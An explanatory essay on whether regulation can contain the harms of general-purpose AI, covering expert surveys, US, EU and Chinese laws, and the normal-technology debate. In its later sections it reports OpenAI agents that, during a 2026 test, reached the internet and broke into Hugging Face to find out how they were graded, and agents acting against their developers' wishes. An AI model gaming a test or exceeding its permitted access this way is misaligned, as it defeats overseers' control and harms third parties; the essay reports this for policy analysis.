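# Whether regulation can contain the harms of general-purpose AI, or whether those harms are structural

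## What the dispute is about

General-purpose AI systems are built for many tasks rather than one. The best known are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, translate, draft documents and write software. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several American states have adopted laws on these systems. People who study them disagree about whether such laws can contain the harms. Some think well-designed rules can, either because the technology is less powerful than its sellers claim or because a law can bind the few companies that make it. Others think the harms come from the technology itself, the way the industry makes money or what AI replaces, and that rules on company behavior leave those causes in place.

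In several recent lawsuits, plaintiffs allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, the plaintiffs claim that the chatbots discouraged young users from seeking help from parents or professionals, took part in sexual conversations with minors and encouraged addictive relationships.

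Suppose the allegations are true. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology will see a dangerous product sold to children, a problem that courts and consumer agencies have seen before and know roughly how to handle. A supporter of binding rules on developers will focus on the company that trained the model and released it without finding out how it talks to a distressed fifteen-year-old, and will want a duty to test before release and to report what goes wrong afterwards. A critic of the industry's economics would reply that the chatbot worked as intended, because companies design AI companions to keep people talking, and a firm whose chatbot told lonely teenagers to log off might lose them to a rival. Others would focus on what the chatbot replaced. On this view, a teenager who confides in a machine when they might have confided in a friend or a school counselor has lost something,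 even when the machine gives decent advice.

The lawsuits will not easily show which explanation is right, because many things affect a young person's mental health and the companies under suspicion often hold the only data on how people use their products.

### The terms

Older AI systems are mostly task-specific. A bank, for example, collects past loans, notes who repaid, and trains a model to predict repayment. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast this with self-supervision, the method behind general-purpose models. For a language model, the training process hides words in ordinary text and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well. Nobody has to specify a use. The model learns an internal representation of language that also serves for tasks it wasn't trained on. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose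 model by what it can do: it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

Harm means damage to people, their property, rights or livelihoods, or the institutions they depend on. The Institute for Law & AI sorts AI's harms into six groups: false information, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. It leaves out AI's environmental damage and disputes over copyright. The groups overlap. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade customers' privacy to collect the data, overcharge them, and charge customers of one race more than those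 of another. Some harms fall on people who neither bought nor sold the product. Economists call these harms externalities. Because the seller does not account for them, it has little reason to reduce them unless someone else gives it one.

Regulation means binding rules from a public authority, with penalties for breaking them. Most of the rules in this dispute are conduct rules, which tell a company what it must or must not do. A structural remedy changes who owns, funds or controls an industry, or how large it may grow. Structural remedies such as breaking up a company also require law, so people who say that regulation cannot contain AI usually mean that conduct rules cannot.

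Containing a harm means reducing it to a level that society accepts. Aviation regulators have contained plane crashes, although some still happen. The acceptable level is a political choice, so two people can agree on every fact about a harm and still disagree about whether a law has contained it.

### Three meanings of "structural"

Much of the disagreement is about what "structural" means. One source of the term in this debate is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on one agent, a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose better behavior would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the situation and the incentives in which people act. A risk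 is structural if changing any one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk about the same.

One proposed example of structural harm is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause and widen the war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

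They also discuss the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A more careful engineer might have left the brake on, but would still have faced the same pressure to switch it off.

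Writers now use "structural" for at least three different claims about AI, and they have different consequences for law.

In one sense of "structural", the harm is built into the technology. A model that can draft a marketing email can also draft a fraudulent one, and it is hard to remove the second ability without damaging the first. Careful developers can therefore reduce the harm only so far. The remaining options are nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a capability, and resilience, which helps society withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) records a related but narrower use of the word, for small failures that cascade through a tightly connected system such as a supply chain.

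Others mean that the harm comes from the industry's incentives and market power. Uber's brake is an example, as is a developer that cuts testing short because its rivals have. A conduct rule has a better chance of working here, since it can bind all the competitors at once and remove the advantage of cutting corners. It fails if the companies are powerful enough to shape the rule or its enforcement, a problem known as regulatory capture.

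The remaining claim is that something is lost when AI displaces people and institutions from work they used to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes mass unemployment, loss of human skills and the erosion of shared knowledge as "systemic risks", which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. These risks are the hardest for a conduct rule to address, because there may be no misconduct to forbid.

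None of these implies that a structural harm is beyond the reach of law, so the claim that regulation will not work needs a separate argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that legislatures, agencies and courts can change structural pressures within a country through regulation and liability that everyone knows about in advance. In their view, the usual obstacle is that the agencies lack money and skill. The problem is harder between countries, because no authority stands above them.

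### Which harms experts rank highest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each severity figure is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

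If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts expect the most severe harm from these five:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as skill at deception or weapons design
- competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

The five have average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The estimated chance of catastrophe ranges from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, and they were far from consensus. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%.

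The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but five still had an 11% or 12% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. By that standard, the experts do not expect moderate measures to contain these five risks. The study attributes much of the remaining risk to market structure and to who receives the gains, which are matters for competition policy and labor protection more than for a developer's safety team.

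That is some support for the structural view, but it is softer than the percentages make it look. Nobody told the experts what the pragmatic measures were, so they imagined different ones, and the survey did not ask which measures work. Specialists in a danger also tend to give higher odds of disaster than practiced forecasters do. And $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths, so the 11% for inequality and unemployment could describe a very large bill. One result even points the other way. Competition between developers is an incentive problem if anything is, yet the experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut its chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. (Part of that may be arithmetic, since a high figure has more room to fall.)

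### The regulator's tools and the law in December 2026

The broadest tool is the conduct rule, such as a duty to test a model before release. Under licensing, nobody may build or sell a system without permission. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company has done what the law or its own policy requires. Disclosure rules make a company publish or report what it knows, including its accidents. Liability lets injured people claim money afterwards, which gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. A ban on a use forbids one thing that people do with a model, rather than the model itself, as the EU does with social scoring.

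American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The table covers only the main laws relevant to general-purpose models. In the state laws, a safety framework is a developer's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Law | Main duty | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
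| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Document the model and summarize its training data; for models with systemic risk, also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
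| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China, interim measures on generative AI services | Keep unlawful content out; security assessment and algorithm filing for public services that can sway opinion | 15 August 2023 | No sum of its own; penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |
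| US federal law | No general safety duty on frontier developers | None | None |

In Washington the argument is still about whether to have such a law at all. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) reported in September that American lawmakers were debating a mandatory "kill switch". President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as the National Law Review noted. Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July 2026 over his administration's strong opposition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

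The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026) both define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. California uses the same threshold. A slow loss of trust in courts or newspapers does not fit that definition. Neither does mass unemployment, so the laws' framework and incident rules do not address job displacement.

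The fines are small for the companies concerned. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. New York's legislature first chose fines of $10 million and $30 million, then lowered them toward California's level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A low maximum fine doesn't necessarily make a law useless, because the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the size of the penalty does. But it makes detection more important, and in California and New York detection depends largely on what developers report and what their employees disclose. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the limits of this approach, stating that it aims to increase transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers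 taking due care.

### Two separate questions

Public argument tends to treat two questions as one: whether claims about AI's power, or about how fast it will change the world, are overstated, and whether rules can contain its harms. A weak technology is not necessarily easy to regulate, nor a powerful one impossible. A hiring tool that works badly can still turn away thousands of good applicants, and employers may buy it anyway because it is cheap. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are powerful and dangerous, and regulators have a long record with both. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, told Chee and colleagues that AI could follow aviation's path to internationally trusted safety checks in much less time, because the goal is already known.

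Serious people hold each of the four combinations of views. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the more dramatic claims about AI and think that society can manage it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, share those doubts but are not confident that society can manage AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously and want binding law. Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, who write about the gradual loss of human influence, take it equally seriously and think that the danger would remain even if every AI system worked as intended. This grouping simplifies everyone's views. Kak, West, Kulveit and Duvenaud also want government to act, but they expect rules on company conduct to fall short.

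| | Conduct rules can contain the harms | Conduct rules cannot contain the harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims about AI's power or speed are overstated** | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, which leaves time to adapt | Kak and Myers West: the main problem is the power of a few companies, and talk of superhuman AI adds to it |
| **The claims are broadly right** | Bengio and Russell: developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe | Kulveit and Duvenaud: people could lose their influence as AI takes over their roles, with no one breaking a rule |

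## The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about dubious and harmful uses of AI. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, but they consider it a normal technology, as they do electricity and the internet. They reject the idea of AI as a kind of new species that may become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything, and escape human control. They think people can stay in control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

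*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the core of the argument, which is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effect on society. At each step, companies, regulators or users have a chance to intervene.

### Why the effects should take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into ordinary use, which can require companies to reorganize and legislatures to change the law. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor, a product made from a language model. Some people start using the editor to build simple apps. Much later, society may adapt to software that everyone can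 tailor to themselves.

Invention can be fast, but innovation is slower, partly because a product that passes its tests may fail in use. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly copying a diagnosis that a human had made. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars learn by crashing repeatedly.

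Diffusion is even slower. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades for the same reason.

The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't require AI to be weak. The guide told readers who had warmed to the view after a disappointing OpenAI release that they had probably misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't turn anyone against it. High test scores therefore can't refute the theory. Very fast adoption in consequential work could, but the two camps already interpret the same adoption figures in opposite ways.

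### Power, and how to withhold it

Narayanan and Kapoor think the concern should be power rather than "intelligence". They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so it can increase human power as well as its own.

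On this account, a catastrophe requires that growing capability give AI systems a great deal of power, and that the systems then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step cannot be prevented, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing, but they want to prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access.

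"AI as Normal Technology" favors overseeing AI with methods that other branches of engineering already use, rather than having a person approve every action. Under that requirement, reviewers would soon approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. Auditors can instead test a system before and after release, and monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an AI agent that books travel would have no access to the payroll.

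Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to give companies much of their incentive to control AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Where the market falls short, they want regulation. American meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, until regulators made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its license and fell behind.

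Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument, because market pressure did not protect the public and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find the cause of a car crash, but researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, which is a large concession. The chatbots in the teenage suicide lawsuits look much more like social media. For such products, the essay proposes gathering evidence early and increasing transparency, but gives no record of these measures succeeding.

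### Why misuse needs a separate argument

The argument that AI will diffuse slowly applies to jobs and the economy, and gives no protection against criminals. A hospital may need years to fit AI into its routines, but a thief can start using it immediately. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly point out that attackers can skip organizational adoption. Their case on misuse depends on the balance between offense and defense, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. A reader can therefore consistently accept their view on jobs and reject their view on safety.

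Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarize someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive message. Each request is harmless by itself, so training the model to refuse would block honest users, while a determined criminal would work around the refusal. They would put most of the defense where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

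Defenders can use AI too. Security engineers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because a company has deeper access to its own systems than an outsider has. Kapoor and Narayanan think language models could also help defenders more than attackers, though they do not expect a smooth transition. The internet's early years were not smooth either, as fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

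### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation would mean measures such as licenses for developers, export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and rival states would have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree. They also think the attempt would do damage, because if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same models and share their flaws. Similarly, worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

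For cybersecurity, resilience means paying people to report flaws, installing fixes faster and using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as those of technology companies. For biological weapons, it means making it harder to act on dangerous information. An attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders and can track dangerous materials, and these measures work equally well whether the attacker learned from AI or from a textbook.

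The essay's long list of resilience measures includes transparency requirements for developers, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the list overlaps with laws that California and New York have since passed. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be. The normal-technology view is therefore more compatible with conduct rules than its opposition to licensing suggests. Its objection is to rules that make a developer answerable for every use of a general-purpose model, since the developer cannot foresee them all.

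Some of the other proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" carry more risk. The essay proposes promoting competition, in part through open-weight models, and admits that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It also urges governments to prefer policies that do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. Releasing powerful open-weight models fails that test because nobody can recall them. This also makes it harder to follow the essay's advice to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

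### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI and accepted half of its argument. He noted in May that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He disagreed about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan summarize his objection as the view that AI is abnormal because new dangers emerge from it that even its developers do not know about beforehand. Thompson thought this could justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

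Kapoor and Narayanan replied by asking what makes an intervention extraordinary, and they proposed three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

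A measure can have each mark to a greater or lesser degree, and the more marks it has, the stronger its justification must be. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and chip export controls as modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone may publish would rank much higher. The test gives a reassuring result for the state laws on frontier models. Those laws are precautionary, but legislatures passed them in the ordinary way, and they mainly require companies to disclose and follow their own safety plans.

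In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also object to what restricting AI would require. They argue that nuclear controls had a scarce material to guard and AI has no equivalent, so restrictions would erode within months as other developers caught up, and governments would then want stronger ones. They ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or keep AI researchers from moving abroad. The question is fair, though it has less force against a law that states its own limits.

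They are less convincing on Thompson's main point, the dangers nobody has foreseen. Their best answer is in the earlier guide, where they acknowledge that the harm some chatbots did to users' mental health surprised most observers. They argue that powerful technologies always produce surprises, so institutions should learn to react quickly instead of relying on prediction. That works for a harm that builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. But many of their defenses are aimed at specific dangers. Screening DNA orders helps only because people already know that someone might order a pathogen, and nobody can build the equivalent for a danger they have not thought of.

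### A defense that needs a capable government

Kapoor and Narayanan ask why governments have not invested in resilience if it is so useful, and their answer weakens their own case. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money. Federal agencies have to work together, build early-warning systems and get information quickly to the people who run hospitals and power grids. The federal government, they write, "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks", which they blame on decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.

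The security specialist Casey Ellis describes the same problem from the defenders' side in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026). Ellis points to an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. An attacker with AI can test exploits against tens of thousands of targets without waiting for next year's budget, while a defender needs a budget and approval, and often has to go through a committee.

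In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cited American air traffic control, which relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of an institution that cannot modernize. In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide after a flood of network traffic destabilized aging equipment. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the FAA's system was one of at least eight American systems to fail within six days. If the country struggles to keep its systems running when no one is attacking them, it will find it hard to defend them against a skilled attacker.

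A weak government would find it easier to write rules for the handful of companies that train frontier models than for the thousands of hospitals and school districts in the United States, many of which have no security staff. That does not make nonproliferation the better policy. Licensing and export controls also need competent officials, and they must keep working for years while training gets cheaper. If a government relies on them alone, one leaked model can undo the whole effort.

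Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most before open-weight models catch up, and they conclude that preparation is urgent. But a school district that replaces its computers every several years cannot do much in a few months, so the places with the weakest defenses would remain exposed under either restriction or preparation. That seems a reason to use both, and have those who can patch fastest do so during the delay.

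Some of the work can proceed without Congress. Software companies improved their own browsers and operating systems, and AI developers now run programs to help defenders, which Kapoor and Narayanan call important but insufficient. Support for resilience also extends well beyond people who think AI is a normal technology. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes the risk of runaway AI seriously and complains that researchers have focused almost entirely on preventing it. He wants immediate investment in resilience for cases where people could not regain control. Yet when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization in November, they described resilience as the most neglected part of society's defenses, a year and a half after the original essay had made it central.

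### The objection that AI is unlike electricity

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) is a long rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by a critic who would like the essay to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed several of the critic's points in 2025, when the blogger Scott Alexander raised similar ones.

The critic grants that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it normal, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI can do the thinking itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They claim only that society should treat AI as it has treated other powerful general-purpose technologies. This clarifies what they mean by "normal" but doesn't answer the critic's objection, because the treatment that worked for electricity may not work for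 a technology that can replace the people who would have to adapt to it.

Another dispute is whether AI can surpass people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it can, except in a few areas such as chess, where speed is decisive. The critic answers that this is true only because they count every improvement in AI as an improvement in the human team. In chess, human partners did help the machine for a while, but by about 2013 they had become useless. Speed also doesn't fully explain AI's advantage. In predicting the shapes of proteins, human methods stalled at around 40% accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also found mathematical proofs that people had sought for years without success. The critic has the stronger argument on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their distinction between capability and power,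 since the ability to prove theorems does not give a system control over anything.

They did make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critic calls both predictions nearly refuted, citing evidence that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and were about a year behind the best human forecasters. On persuasion, the critic cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually argued more persuasively than humans did. Neither result quite contradicts the prediction, because the models had not yet beaten expert forecasters, and people can change their opinion in a debate without acting against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks more likely to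 fail.

The critic's most concrete fear is that a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen, which would not require the AI to rebel. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with their downstream defenses, which are sensible but have a gap that cybersecurity does not. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, compare the human body to computer code, with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Nobody can send out an overnight fix for the body as a software company can for its code, so nearly everything depends on stopping the attacker beforehand. Some of the attackers who worry the critic are governments with their own laboratories.

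They also disagree about how to reason when the odds are unknown. The critic thinks a large enough disaster deserves priority even if it is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of such a disaster, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Better forecasts would not settle this dispute, because it is partly about what a government may legitimately do.

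### What the 2026 incidents changed

The critic also objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that companies would control their AI because uncontrolled AI is bad business. The critic argued that companies in a race would accept an uncontrolled AI's errors to get ahead, and events soon supported this objection.

During a test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular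 areas such as hacking, and that they now think it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage.

These corrections are serious because the 2025 guide had placed AI's risks at deployment, and the Hugging Face attack happened before any deployment. None of the many steps that were supposed to give society time to intervene had begun.

Kapoor and Narayanan keep the rest of the framework. They point out that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and that the agents' behavior came to light while they were still clumsy and did little damage. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise blames faults in the test environments that years-old security standards would have caught. Both readings are reassuring about the technology but fault the companies, which had the means to prevent the incidents and did not use them.

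Narayanan has also become more explicit about what would change his mind. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they might be wrong. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, and gave self-improving AI as an example of such a break. The new organization's research now includes measuring progress toward self-improving AI.

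Their policy advice has also changed. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies organize their safety work. Thallam suggests that Congress require companies to report such incidents. All of these measures would bind developers before they release a model, the stage that received the least attention in the original essay.

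## The case for binding rules on developers

Kapoor and Narayanan called for liability after the 2026 incidents, but others had wanted binding rules on developers for years. Two of the best known, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, hold nearly opposite views of the technology.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues in *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) that AI systems state falsehoods with confidence, that their makers act less responsibly than they talk, that the products fall far short of the promises, and that a few companies are gaining too much power. He wants regulation because people rely on these systems despite their errors. Chatbots are right often enough that users stop checking them, and employers already use such systems to judge job applications.

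Gary Marcus's proposals include disclosure of training data, testing before wide release, liability for harm and a permanent federal agency. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), he compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody expects senators to study the trial data for a new weight-loss drug, and they are no better placed to assess each new AI model. He also hopes that rules would improve the science by giving companies a reason to look for more dependable methods than building ever larger models of the same kind.

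Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, worries that AI will become too capable to control. In "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" (*Science*, 2024), he, Russell and others argued that developers of the most powerful systems should have to demonstrate that these are safe, and that governments should be ready to license them. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues describe how regulation might require developers of frontier models to test for dangerous capabilities, keep risk below a set threshold, let outsiders examine the model, report incidents and make a board committee responsible for risk. They do not trust voluntary commitments to achieve this, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

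In September 2026 Marcus even adopted the other camp's wording. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent ban by one country too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He preferred wording from Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Aguirre's rule would let a company develop more powerful and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that it can control them.

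That rule doesn't require agreement about how capable AI will become. An unreliable system would struggle to pass, and so would a very capable one that nobody knows how to control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had both faults, since they were skilled enough to break in and could not be relied on to stay inside their test. Some of Marcus's older evidence is now less convincing. In 2024 he made fun of a chatbot that could not work out how a man and a woman might cross a river in a boat, but AI has since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for years. He now relies more on evidence of agents acting against their developers' wishes. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wants the government to treat such agents like cars with defective brakes.

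### Why not leave it to the companies?

Marcus's favorite example of how companies behave is Microsoft, which in 2016 withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day, after users had taught it to repeat Nazi slogans. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown how much money there might be in chatbots. When Microsoft's new chatbot, Sydney, told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should get a divorce, the company added some restrictions but kept it available. Marcus thinks the money explains the difference, although Sydney's remarks were also less damaging to Microsoft's reputation than Tay's.

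The White House still prefers self-regulation. Technology executives met President Trump on September 29, 2026. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Gary Marcus argued that the companies needed outside control. Trump answered such demands by saying that the country must not lose its lead over China. His administration's new accord with AI companies is voluntary. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they receive. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus has since predicted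 that AI will cause deaths and said that self-policing leaves infrastructure exposed.

### Making the developer pay

Marcus compares AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to deal with the pollution. The usual economic remedy for such an externality is to make the polluter pay, so that it has a financial incentive to prevent the harm.

Suppose a company's model has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, and a safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm, the probability times the damage, would fall from $100 million a year to $20 million. The safeguard would therefore prevent $80 million in expected harm a year for $20 million. A company that has to pay for all the damage it causes will buy the safeguard even if no official requires it.

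Now suppose the company has only $300 million. It cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The safeguard reduces the company's own expected loss from $15 million to $3 million, a saving of $12 million. Because the safeguard costs $20 million, the company doesn't buy it. Any company with less than $500 million to lose would make the same choice, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million.

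A rich company can reach the same result if it expects to win in court, because its expected saving drops below $20 million when victims have less than a one-in-four chance of making it pay. The fines in the American state laws are too low to help much. Even if New York required this safeguard, which it doesn't, one $3 million fine a year would raise the poorer company's saving only from $12 million to $15 million.

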